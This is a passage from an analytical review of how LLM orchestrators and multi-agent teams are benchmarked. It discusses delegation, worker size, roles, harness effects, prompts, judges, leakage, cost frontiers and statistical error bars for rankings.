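- grant each worker only the tools and files it needs
- schedule workers in parallel, in the background or as a continuation of earlier work
- write short programs that run several workers in stages
- merge the results into a finished piece of work

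All the workers run on two fixed models from Google's Gemma 4 family. Scripts check the answers, with no language model as judge. The overall score is

tasks completed × (tools + read-only + files + media) / 4

The tools measure is the share of granted tool types that a worker used, and the files measure is the share of granted files that it opened. The read-only measure checks that workers meant only to read had no tools for changing files. The media measure checks that workers chosen for images, video or sound opened such files. Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% of the rounds and scored 76.4 on tools, 98.8 on files, 49.2 on read-only and 97.9 on media. Multiplying its completion rate by the average of these scores, 80.6%, gives an overall score of 60.0, the highest of twelve models.

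Gemini 3.5 Flash came second with 53.8. The models in second to eleventh place scored within 9.9 points of each other in a single run of the benchmark. Price did not reliably indicate quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46.4 for $1.70 in orchestrator fees, while Claude Fable 5's run cost $92.80.

No model reached 50% on the files measure, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that granting access is the main weakness of current orchestrators. Granting too much access is risky because it lets a worker that goes wrong do more damage. But 100% isn't a realistic target, because an orchestrator that sends a worker to search a folder can't know in advance which files the worker will open. A worker could also raise the score by opening every file, including those it didn't need.

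The penalty for careless management also has little effect on the ranking. For eleven of the twelve models, the average of the four measures falls between about 76% and 81%, while task completion ranges from 56.6% to 74.4%. Differences in the overall score therefore come mostly from task completion. GPT-5.5 gains the most from the adjustment, moving from sixth place to third.

The separate measures are more useful than the overall score. Workers directed by GPT-5.5 tried to open forbidden files an average of 0.48 times each, compared with 5.78 times for those directed by DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since the workers ran on the same models, the difference probably comes from the instructions and permissions they received. A developer handling confidential records would care far more about this difference than about a few points of overall score.

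### Knowing when to work alone

Both benchmarks force the orchestrator to delegate, so they cannot test whether it can judge when to delegate. Delegating too little and delegating too much are both problems. Claude Opus 4.6 planned badly on HotpotQA because it answered from memory when it should have delegated, while other models delegate when they don't need help.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) let the orchestrator choose whether to do the work itself or bring in workers. The study labelled 166 office tasks in advance, 89 as needing workers and 77 as not needing them. GPT-5.6 Sol brought in workers on 93.5% of the tasks labelled as not needing them. MiniMax M3 made the opposite mistake, working alone on 79.7% of the tasks labelled as needing workers.

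These labels are debatable. When DeepSeek V4 Flash received the researchers' delegation plans, it succeeded about as often as it did alone and took fewer steps, but the tasks it solved cost roughly 3.2 times as much by the researchers' cost index. So a model that declined to delegate on some of those tasks may have made a sensible choice.

The comparison with working alone is harder to dispute. Kimi K3 was the only model that succeeded more often, worked faster and cost less when it delegated. Its success rate rose by 10.2 points and its cost fell by $0.40 a task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell and its cost rose by $4.20 a task. However, across eight models, Ding and colleagues found 625 cases in which the delegation set-up beat the single-agent one, and in 305 of them the orchestrator had created no workers, so the different instructions or chance must have made the difference.

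### How much the workers matter

Testing an orchestrator with a fixed pool of workers, like testing with a fixed set of drafts, ties the results to one kind of team. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger workers might make up for a careless orchestrator, while weaker ones might force a careful orchestrator to grant too much access. Some orchestrators are even trained for a particular pool. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out that developers often train one model both to plan and to pick workers, and must retrain it when the pool changes.

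Orchestrators also do better when they know their workers. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 notes drawn from its earlier runs, covering general procedures, practical tips and how each worker model had performed. Its score on software failures rose from 10.00 to 16.42. Across four tasks, removing the worker profiles hurt more than removing either other kind of note. With GPT-5.4's notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 40.50 to 51.44 on long surveys, above GPT-5.4's original 48.19. Since the notes came from the benchmark's own tasks, some of these gains may reflect familiarity with the test. Still, a team that has used the same workers for months may rank orchestrators differently from a benchmark that describes the workers in a few lines.

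Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, varied the sizes of the orchestrator and the workers separately. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The workers searched the web, ran code and read files, and the test was GAIA, a set of practical questions that often need tools and several steps. These are the percentages of correct answers with an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator:

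| Orchestrator's thinking mode | 1.7B workers | 8B workers | 32B workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| Off | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |

With thinking on, the orchestrator writes out its reasoning before it acts. In this mode, making the workers almost 19 times as large raised the score by 0.6 points, or one question out of 165. With thinking off, the same change raised it by 5.4 points, or nine questions.

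Part of the explanation may be that a thinking orchestrator used its workers less. Averaged over the study's benchmarks, tool calls fell from 2.7 per question to 1.1. The workers were still essential, since removing the web searcher cut the GAIA score from 23.0 to 13.3, but a very small model could run the searches.

Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity matters more than the workers'. Their figures support this for whether thinking is enabled, but not for model size. With 8B workers and thinking enabled for every agent, the 8B orchestrator scored 24.8 and the 32B orchestrator scored 21.2.

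The result is a good reason to try small workers for simple lookups, but it doesn't establish a general rule. It comes from one model family, three narrow jobs and a team that got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. Ruan and colleagues reached 80.00% on GAIA's validation questions with Gemini 3 Flash, and a team that accurate may fail for quite different reasons. A worker that has to repair a large program also has far more ways to fail than one that runs a search.

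*OptAgent* (2026), a study of agents for managing buildings, tested 25 pairings of orchestrator and worker size. It found that the orchestrator's decisions were critical, but that larger models did not always perform better. On tasks that needed several agents, a medium-sized model chose the right tool 44.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a small one. The medium model tended to attempt elaborate plans that it could not carry out.

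### Whether assigned roles distort the test

Every benchmark in this section designates an orchestrator, and some also specify the workers' specialities. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Silo-Bench* that such roles introduce assumptions. For example, a model told to act as a doctor may do worse on a question about art, in which case its score reflects both its ability to coordinate and its response to the assigned role.

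Their alternative assigns the agents no roles. It splits the data for a task, such as finding the largest number in a list, equally among 2 to 100 agents, all running on the same model. The agents decide what to share and with whom, and each must submit an answer based on all the data. The 30 tasks range from simple totals to sorting, where any agent may need data from any other. Across 1,620 experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%.

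Task difficulty explains only part of this. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80.0% of the time when one agent held all the data and 41.0% when two agents each held half. Agents often submitted answers too early. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others, and gave 208 instead of the correct answer, 114.

The agents also invented roles. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which became the aggregator. This worked well on easy tasks but hurt performance on the hardest ones, where the aggregator received more data than it could handle. Leaving roles out of the prompt therefore means that the agents assign them themselves. Since every agent runs on the same model, the result cannot show which model would make the best aggregator.

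Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, goes further and argues that developers should stop assigning roles altogether. In one arrangement, a coordinator gave each agent a role and the agents then worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, read the finished work of those before them and chose their own roles. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language-model judge scored the second arrangement 0.875 for quality and the first 0.767, a 14% advantage. The advantage was about 12% with DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.

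In that comparison, the agents that chose their own roles could also see more of each other's work. A smaller pilot with GPT-4.1-mini helps to separate the two effects. Agents that chose roles after reading their predecessors' work scored 0.724, compared with 0.640 for the coordinator and 0.503 for agents that chose simultaneously, knowing only what roles they had held on earlier tasks. Most of the benefit seems to come from reading finished work, which a developer could also allow in a team with assigned roles.

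Choosing their own roles also suits some models better than others. Compared with fixed roles, free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's quality by 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. Dochkina takes this to mean that only strong models benefit from organizing themselves. Such a capability threshold is far from established, because the tasks were synthetic, a language model judged the results and only two models were compared. But if the effect is real, a test without assigned roles could favour the wrong model for a team that assigns them.

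The best argument for role tests is that many developers give their agents fixed roles. Qi and colleagues report that fixed roles are common in structured software work and in fields such as healthcare, where developers value consistency, although they adapt poorly to unexpected tasks. A developer who has already decided to have a planner and a critic needs to know which model does each job well under those instructions, and the model's reaction to the job title is part of what the developer wants to measure. There is also some evidence that structure helps agents that otherwise coordinate badly. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved results on a distributed sorting task by having agents exchange key facts early and verify the answer before a single final submission.

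The objection holds for scores presented as general measures of coordination, because small changes in the roles can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Ding and colleagues replaced an explorer and a coder with six specialist workers, such as a financial analyst and a report builder, and kept DeepSeek V4 Flash as the orchestrator. Their combined index of delegation quality rose from 11.6 to 20.8. The model failed to bring in workers on 16.8% of the tasks labelled as needing them, down from 52.8%, but it brought them in on 57.1% of the tasks labelled as not needing them, up from 9.0%. Its success relative to working alone barely changed. Anyone choosing an orchestrator should therefore test it with the worker descriptions it will have in practice.

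## Giving every model equal conditions

Ding and colleagues found that one orchestrator delegated very differently when they changed the descriptions of its workers. Benchmark builders make dozens of similar choices about prompts, tools, limits and how the harness reads answers. A choice that suits one model can lower another's score by more than the gap between adjacent models in a ranking.

### Same settings or best settings

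In a same-settings comparison, every model gets the same prompts, tools and limits. This shows what happens when a developer swaps the model in an existing system and changes nothing else. It would be useful to a company with a working coding assistant, or to a researcher who needs to know that a difference in results came from the model.

In a best-settings comparison, the tester sets up each model as well as possible, with its own prompts, tools and limits. This shows how good a system built around that model could be. The comparison suits a developer who is starting from scratch and has time to tune.

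Neither using identical settings for every model nor finding the best settings for each one is automatically fair. Identical settings can favor one model, because somebody usually wrote the prompts while watching how that model responded to them. The best settings found for each model depend on the effort spent looking, so a tester who spends a week on one model and an hour on another has mostly measured the difference in effort. The remedy is to give every model the same tuning budget and to tune on questions that are not in the test.

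Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two designs as valid. A locked-harness test runs every model in one published harness, and its ranking holds for that harness. A factorial test runs every model in several harnesses and shows how much the ranking changes across them. It also gives each model's best result, though taking the highest of several scores favors models whose scores vary a lot.

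### Output format

Ye and colleagues built four kinds of team and ran each one entirely on a single model. These are some of their scores on mathematics questions:

| Team design | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 79.20 | 76.80 | 85.20 |
| X-MAS-Proto | 10.40 | 78.80 | 82.00 |
| AgentVerse | 2.40 | 66.80 | 83.20 |
| DyLAN | 0.00 | 75.20 | 81.60 |

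Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized for mathematics, beat a general model more than three times its size in LLM-Debate, where the agents answer the question and then discuss their answers. In AgentVerse, where agents also assign roles, criticize and evaluate, it got almost nothing right. Ye and colleagues attribute its low scores to limited generalizability, but the model could clearly do the mathematics. It probably failed at the other tasks or wrote replies that the harness could not parse.

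The published scores cannot separate those two explanations, because an unreadable role assignment and a useless one both lead to a wrong answer. A benchmark could separate them by reporting how often the harness failed to parse each model's output. If most of the failures came from parsing, a retry or a more forgiving parser might raise the model's score. A developer who intends to use AgentVerse unchanged can therefore rely on the 2.40, but one who is free to change the harness should not.

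### Token limits

X-MAS-Bench caps every model's output at 8,192 tokens. This mainly disadvantages reasoning models, which may use up the allowance before they reach an answer.

The team experiments may show this too. A team using only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, scored 71.49 on coding in X-MAS-Proto but 0.00 on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The same model scored 40.00 on AIME 2024 in DyLAN. If the cap also applied to the teams, long reasoning on hard mathematics could explain the zero in X-MAS-Proto, since the model evidently handled that system's formats when writing code. In AgentVerse it did badly on both, scoring 11.65 on coding and 0.00 on mathematics, which looks more like a format problem.

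Raising the limit does not help every model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models across several benchmarks and harnesses. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave the same or lower accuracy.

Reasoning settings are also hard to equalize. "High" reasoning meant 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models in that study, while OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its settings allow, so two models set to "high" can have very different limits. Testers can at least publish how often each model hit the limit. If one model hit it on 20% of questions and the others almost never did, the limit partly determines the ranking.

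### Prompts

A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites an agent's instructions, tries out the new versions and keeps the ones that work better. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, applied four of them to teams of three specialists and a summarizer. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks for two of the models, each filling all four roles:

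| Prompts | Qwen3.5-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 66.80 | 66.41 |
| Tuned with TPE | 67.96 | 66.30 |
| Tuned with SPO | 66.33 | 67.72 |
| Tuned with MASPOB | 68.14 | 67.61 |
| Tuned with MASPO | 68.17 | 67.97 |

Qwen3.5-27B leads with the default prompts and after tuning with three of the four optimizers. It loses after tuning with the fourth, SPO, which has a language model compare the outputs of rival prompts. Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so the table is best read as a warning against ranking the two models by their averages.

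Results on the separate benchmarks are more consistent. With all five sets of prompts, Qwen3.5-27B did better on graduate-level science, by 6.6 to 10.6 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on programming and on calling software functions. These differences would hold if the prompts changed, and they are more useful to a developer than an average in which they nearly cancel out.

The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the prompts for this pair. Cai and colleagues also tested untuned teams in four other layouts, such as a chain of predictors and reviewers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash outperformed the other model in all four. A tester who had used only the layout with a summarizer would have picked the other model.

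Tuning prompts for one model and then switching to another can lower scores and raise running costs. Cai and colleagues' method, UniMASO, searches for prompts and model assignments together. When they changed it to tune the prompts first and assign models afterwards, the average score fell from 70.40 to 66.39 and the cost of running the team doubled. They suggest that the prompts suited the models used in those roles during tuning. A new model in a same-settings test is in much the same position if the prompts were developed with the model it would replace.

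An instruction that isn't tailored to any model can still favour some models. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this so strictly that it withheld answers it had found and lost points, while other agents gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns.

### The harness as a whole

Researchers have also begun to compare whole harnesses. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven ready-made harnesses on 274 office, data and software tasks. They also ran seven of the models on 26 tasks involving images or other media. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools and way of managing a long conversation. Each model's output could be as long as the model supported, and each run could last up to 150 turns.

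Scripts check the finished files and records. If xⱼ is 1 when part j of a task passes and 0 when it fails, and wⱼ is that part's weight, the score is

Q = g × Σ wⱼxⱼ

where g is 0 if the agent did something prohibited, such as disclosing sensitive data, and 1 otherwise. In a data-cleaning task, an agent that gets everything right except a report worth 0.21 scores 0.79.

These are average scores out of 100 on the 274 general tasks for five of the models:

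| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 64.8 | 69.5 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 69.0 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 58.3 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 34.3 |

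GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of the ten models in every harness except Nanobot, so the winner is fairly consistent across harnesses. The lower ranks vary more. Five different models came second in the six harnesses that Sol won, and Kimi K3 ranked ninth in Claude Code and third in OpenCode.

Some of this movement arises because one harness is better than another for everybody. To find what is peculiar to a pairing, Yao and colleagues calculate

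interaction = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Kimi K3 averaged 66.03 across the harnesses, the ten models averaged 65.89 in Claude Code, and the overall average was 64.95. If the effects of model and harness were additive, Kimi K3 would have scored about 67 in Claude Code. It scored 60, so the interaction between model and harness is about −7 points. A test that ran every model in Claude Code with the same settings would have made this seven-point shortfall look like a weakness of Kimi K3 itself.

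A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 39 points lower with Goose than with OpenCode. In 261 inspected Goose runs, it called tools that did not exist 69 times, nearly always one named "read" or "read_file". OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose models have to read text files through the command line, which the other models managed to do. The missing tool explains only part of the gap. The bad calls occurred in 33 tasks, and raising all of those from zero to full marks would have added less than 13 points to the score. In other Goose runs, Qwen reached the right decisions but never wrote them up.

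A turn limit can also put only one pairing of model and harness at a disadvantage. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 40 model calls on 85 tasks in Nanobot and on none in the other six harnesses. Of those 85 runs, 51 scored at least 0.80. A limit of 40 calls, which a tester might set to save money, would have hurt only that pairing.

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. They cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, where six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it was run in Claude Code instead. Adding one search agent to otherwise identical systems reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

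In broader tests, the effects of the harness and the model are closer in size. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a software benchmark in which the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the model by 29.4. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another analysis that found a larger spread across models. Yao and colleagues reached eight of their ten models through commercial services. For these eight, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points, depending on the model, and the gap between the best and worst model was 4.8 to 11.6 points, depending on the harness. The strong version of Zhang and colleagues' claim therefore looks doubtful, but a developer would be unwise to treat either choice as minor.

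*Harness-Bench* ran each combination only once per task, so some of the apparent interactions may be due to chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) proposes a way to separate the variation caused by the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran every task four times in each combination, which suits this kind of analysis.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was an earlier attempt to standardize such comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Before they began, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of those models in the same harness. On a set of web browsing tasks, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Testing every model in just one of these harnesses to keep conditions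 equal would have favoured one company's models.

A general-purpose harness did not solve the problem, since specialized harnesses beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on software repair. But specialized harnesses can go out of date. Princeton University's *HAL* team later reported on its website that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better at reproducing papers in a harness based on Claude Code than in the one built for the benchmark. After also correcting some grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved.

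A model can perform better in an outside harness than in one built by its own developer. On the general tasks in *Harness-Bench*, OpenAI's Codex ranked sixth of seven harnesses for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yao and colleagues instead chose a harness for each model using some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with one shared harness, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14. A single good harness may therefore be fair enough for comparing average scores, while a developer who needs tasks completed in full has more reason to match the harness to the model.

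Conditions can also change without the tester's knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name, and that resellers may serve versions stored at different numerical precision. When OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for two of its models, several harnesses broke. A benchmark should therefore record the model's name, the provider and the date of each run.

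### Judges, drafts and leaked questions

A language model that grades answers may be too lenient with those from related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found this bias in models that check solutions. Even a small bias can matter to a ranking. If a candidate gets 40% of the questions wrong and a related judge passes an extra 5% of those wrong answers, the candidate's score rises by two percentage points.

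Yao and colleagues avoided this by grading with scripts. Scripts can also be wrong, so they checked that a reference solution to every task received full marks. Cai and colleagues graded their final results against answer keys, but during the search they had Qwen3.5-27B compare the outputs of rival configurations. Three of their five candidate models were also from the Qwen family, so any favouritism could have affected which team the search picked, though not the marks that team then received. Where only a language model can do the grading, a tester can repeat it with a judge from another company and check whether the ranking of the candidates stays the same.

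Fixed drafts raise the same problem for revisers as well as evaluators. A reviser may miss mistakes in a draft by another model from the same company, since such models tend to make the same mistakes. Whether this handicap is unfair depends on the team the developer has in mind. In a homogeneous team, every draft comes from the same model as the reviser, so testing revisers only on drafts from unrelated models would be misleading.

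Some models may have been trained on the test questions. X-MAS-Bench uses well-known sets such as MATH and HumanEval, which have been public since 2021, so any of its candidates could have been trained on them. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, tries to prevent this by continually adding new problems. Cai and colleagues used its problems from February to May 2025 to test models released in 2026, so those problems may also have been in the training data.

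Leaks also happen while a test is running. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents working on AssistantBench came across the published answers online. They also had to discard all results from the official harness for an airline customer-service benchmark because its prompt contained actual test examples. They discovered this only by having a language model search the run records, since the leak was not apparent from the scores.

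Tuning can also leak test questions. For each benchmark, Cai and colleagues tuned on 50 questions from the test, without the answers. For programming, that was over a third of the 131 problems. They checked the effect in mathematics by tuning on one set of problems and testing on another. One score fell from 82.42 to 81.25 and the other rose from 85.80 to 86.00, so the leak seems to have mattered little there. They did not repeat the check for programming.

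### Comparing at equal cost

Two teams of agents are not competing under equal conditions if one spends seven times as much as the other, even if their prompts and tools are identical. An equal-cost comparison gives each configuration the same budget and measures how well it performs. With a cheaper model, that budget might cover more agents, longer reasoning or extra attempts.

Cai and colleagues measured cost by counting each agent's input and output tokens and multiplying them by a weight for the model. The weights for input run from 1 for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, to 72 for the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Output tokens weigh three or four times as much. Costs in the table are averages per benchmark, in millions of weighted tokens:

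| Configuration | Average score | Cost | Beaten on both score and cost by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team on Qwen3.5-4B, tuned with MASPO | 60.36 | 6.08 | None |
| Team on Qwen3.5-9B, tuned with MASPO | 64.00 | 12.18 | None |
| One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, tuned with SPO | 68.25 | 30.65 | None |
| Mixed team found by UniMASO | 70.40 | 30.92 | None |
| Team on Qwen3.5-27B, tuned with MASPO | 68.17 | 47.44 | Single agent and mixed team |
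| Team on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tuned with MASPO | 67.97 | 66.38 | Single agent and mixed team |
| Team on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tuned with MASPO | 69.79 | 208.28 | Mixed team |

The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both score and cost. A developer who cares only about these two measures can ignore the rest and choose from the frontier based on how much a better answer is worth to them.

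Cai and colleagues emphasize that the mixed team scored slightly higher than the best single-model team at 85.2% less cost. But the single-model team was expensive for its score, because one agent running on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also cost about 85% less and scored only 1.54 points lower. Comparing the mixed team with that single agent is a fairer measure of what mixing achieved, since the two cost almost the same. The mixed team scored 2.15 points higher overall because it did better on mathematics, science and questions that span several documents, but it scored 3.8 points lower on programming.

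The costs can be made exactly equal. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can split tasks between two configurations to get any weighted average of their scores and costs. If 1.4% of questions went to the Qwen3.5-9B team and the rest to the mixed team, the average cost would match the single agent's 30.65 and the expected score would be about 70.3.

A new search might not find such a cheap team. UniMASO has a setting for how heavily it penalizes cost, and Cai and colleagues tried five values. All five gave average scores between 69.83 and 70.40. The default happened to give both the highest score and the cheapest team, which cost 30.92, while the other four teams cost between 45.11 and 60.78. Someone repeating the search could easily end up with a team that costs 50% more than the single agent.

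A frontier also covers only the configurations that somebody tried. In another of Cai and colleagues' layouts, a separate model chooses which agent acts next. With default prompts, a team on Qwen3.5-9B scored 67.04 at a cost of 7.61, and a mixed team scored 70.37 at 20.56. When this layout's results are added to the table, only the original mixed team stays on the frontier, by 0.03 points. The published costs appear to leave out the model that chooses the next agent, which could noticeably understate the cost of the cheapest teams.

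Cost comparisons also depend on which prices are used. Cai and colleagues treat DeepSeek-V4-Pro as three times as expensive as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At the official prices that Yao and colleagues used, Pro was about nine times as expensive for new input and 14 times for output, but only 1.6 times for input that the provider had stored from an earlier call. Teams that rely on Flash could look much better under those prices, depending on how much text they resend. Prices also change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, and they publish frontiers in tokens as well as dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one.

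The costs in the table exclude tuning. The calls that proposed and judged new configurations for UniMASO used 206.3 million weighted tokens over the five benchmarks, more than the 155 million needed to run the finished team on all 1,585 test questions. If the mixed team replaced the DeepSeek-V4-Pro team, it would save enough tokens to make up for the tuning after about 370 questions. The single agent uses as many weighted tokens as the mixed team, so replacing it would never make up for the tuning and would improve only accuracy.

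Finally, the frontier depends on what counts as success. With GPT-5.6 Luna in *Harness-Bench*, three harnesses were on the frontier when Yao and colleagues used average scores, but only OpenClaw remained when they counted only tasks completed in full. OpenClaw completed 26.3% of tasks at about one cent each, while Claude Code, which had the best average score, completed 24.1% at 1.7 cents. Paying more for Claude Code might be reasonable if a developer's users can finish a partly done job, but not if the job must be done without further work.

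## Turning scores in many domains and functions into a ranking

Luck affects scores even when every model is tested under the same conditions. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally good ones would give somewhat different results. Most models answer with some randomness, so repeating the same questions also changes the score. Before combining scores into a ranking, a tester needs to know which gaps between them are too large to be due to luck.

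### How far off a score can be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard statistics for this problem to language-model tests. The approach treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score falls within two standard errors of the model's accuracy on the whole pool. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points for 500 questions and 1.0 for 2,000.

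Each combination of domain and function in X-MAS-Bench has about 2,000 questions or slightly more. The top three chatbots at answering mathematics questions scored 69.2, 68.8 and 68.2, and the published table gives no error bars. If two models were tested on separate samples of 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so the one-point gap between first and third place would be weak evidence that the first model is better.

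The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask many questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

X-MAS-Bench also has related questions. Its coding cells draw on both HumanEval and HumanEval-Plus, which contain the same problems with different numbers of tests. Its science sets include both GPQA Main and GPQA Diamond, which is a subset of GPQA Main. These cells therefore provide less independent evidence than their question counts suggest.

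### Comparing models on the same questions

Models that take the same test mostly find the same questions hard. An unlucky selection lowers all their scores together, which leaves the differences between them fairly stable. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question. Let b be the share of questions that only model A gets right, and c the share that only model B gets right. A's lead is b − c, with a standard error of

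√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to b or c. Suppose A leads by one point over 2,000 questions. If exactly one of the models is right on 20% of the questions, the standard error is 1.0 point and the lead could easily be luck. If that happens on only 5% of the questions, the standard error is 0.5 points and the same lead is barely convincing.

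*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. By that rule, a lead in an X-MAS-Bench cell is worth taking seriously only if it is at least roughly two points. In 22 of the 25 cells, the best chatbot leads the runner-up by less than that. The exceptions are answering coding questions (3.2 points), answering finance questions (3.0) and aggregating code (5.3).

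A proper paired test needs each model's result on every question, which a table of averages does not include. If a benchmark publishes these results, anyone can compare any two models this way.

### Why agents need repeated runs

Agents take many steps, and a small early difference can change everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They ran each combination on the full set ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 task attempts in all. The best and worst scores from ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

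In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens of its reasoning. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and fixed the problem. Both runs used temperature zero, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause differences at that setting.

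Setting the temperature to zero can also change the ability being tested. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

Let σ be the standard deviation between identical runs and δ the difference that a tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

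15.7 × (σ / δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark. With the typical σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs and a one-point difference takes 36. Few benchmarks come close to that. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) shows what can happen with fewer. On a failure-diagnosis test, the Codex harness with a weaker model solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases on three passes. A rival agent solved between 66% and 71%, so a single pass of each could have put either one ahead.

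Repeated runs also reveal how reliable an agent is. If an agent solves a task in c of R runs, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed, called pass^k, are

pass@k = 1 − C(R − c, k) / C(R, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(R, k)

where C counts the ways of choosing k runs. The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview had an average score of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the orchestrator can recognize a good result and retry a bad one, a worker's pass@5 may matter most. A team that acts on the worker's first answer has more use for pass^5.

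More runs cannot compensate for too few questions. If V is the variance in difficulty between questions and E the average variance between attempts at the same question, the squared standard error with K attempts per question is

(V + E / K) / n

In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, doubling the number of attempts per question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it for the same number of model runs. Extra attempts make most sense when new questions take a lot of work to write, as they often do for agents.

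Gao and colleagues ran selected combinations of task and orchestrator in *SwarmBench* five times each, and the standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.6 points. These figures make the scores look more precise than they are, because every run used the same 50 samples per task. Qwen3.5-397B solved 64% of the mathematics problems with a reported standard deviation of 0.7 points, but the standard error for a score of 64% on 50 problems is 6.8 points.

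*MARO* (2026), a study of multi-agent question answering over Korean policy reports, is a better example to follow. It uses paired differences and clustered errors, and runs every configuration three times.

### The luckiest of 27 models

Picking the highest score favours models that were lucky. If 27 models are equally good and their luck is independent, the top score will be, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the models' true accuracy. In a cell with 2,000 questions where every model's true accuracy is 70%, the top score would be about 72%.

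The bias is smaller when models answer the same questions, because they share some of the luck. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the winner's score would be about 1.4 points too high. The bias is also smaller when one model is clearly better than the rest. But a developer who picks the top scorer from a close group should expect it to do somewhat worse on new questions.

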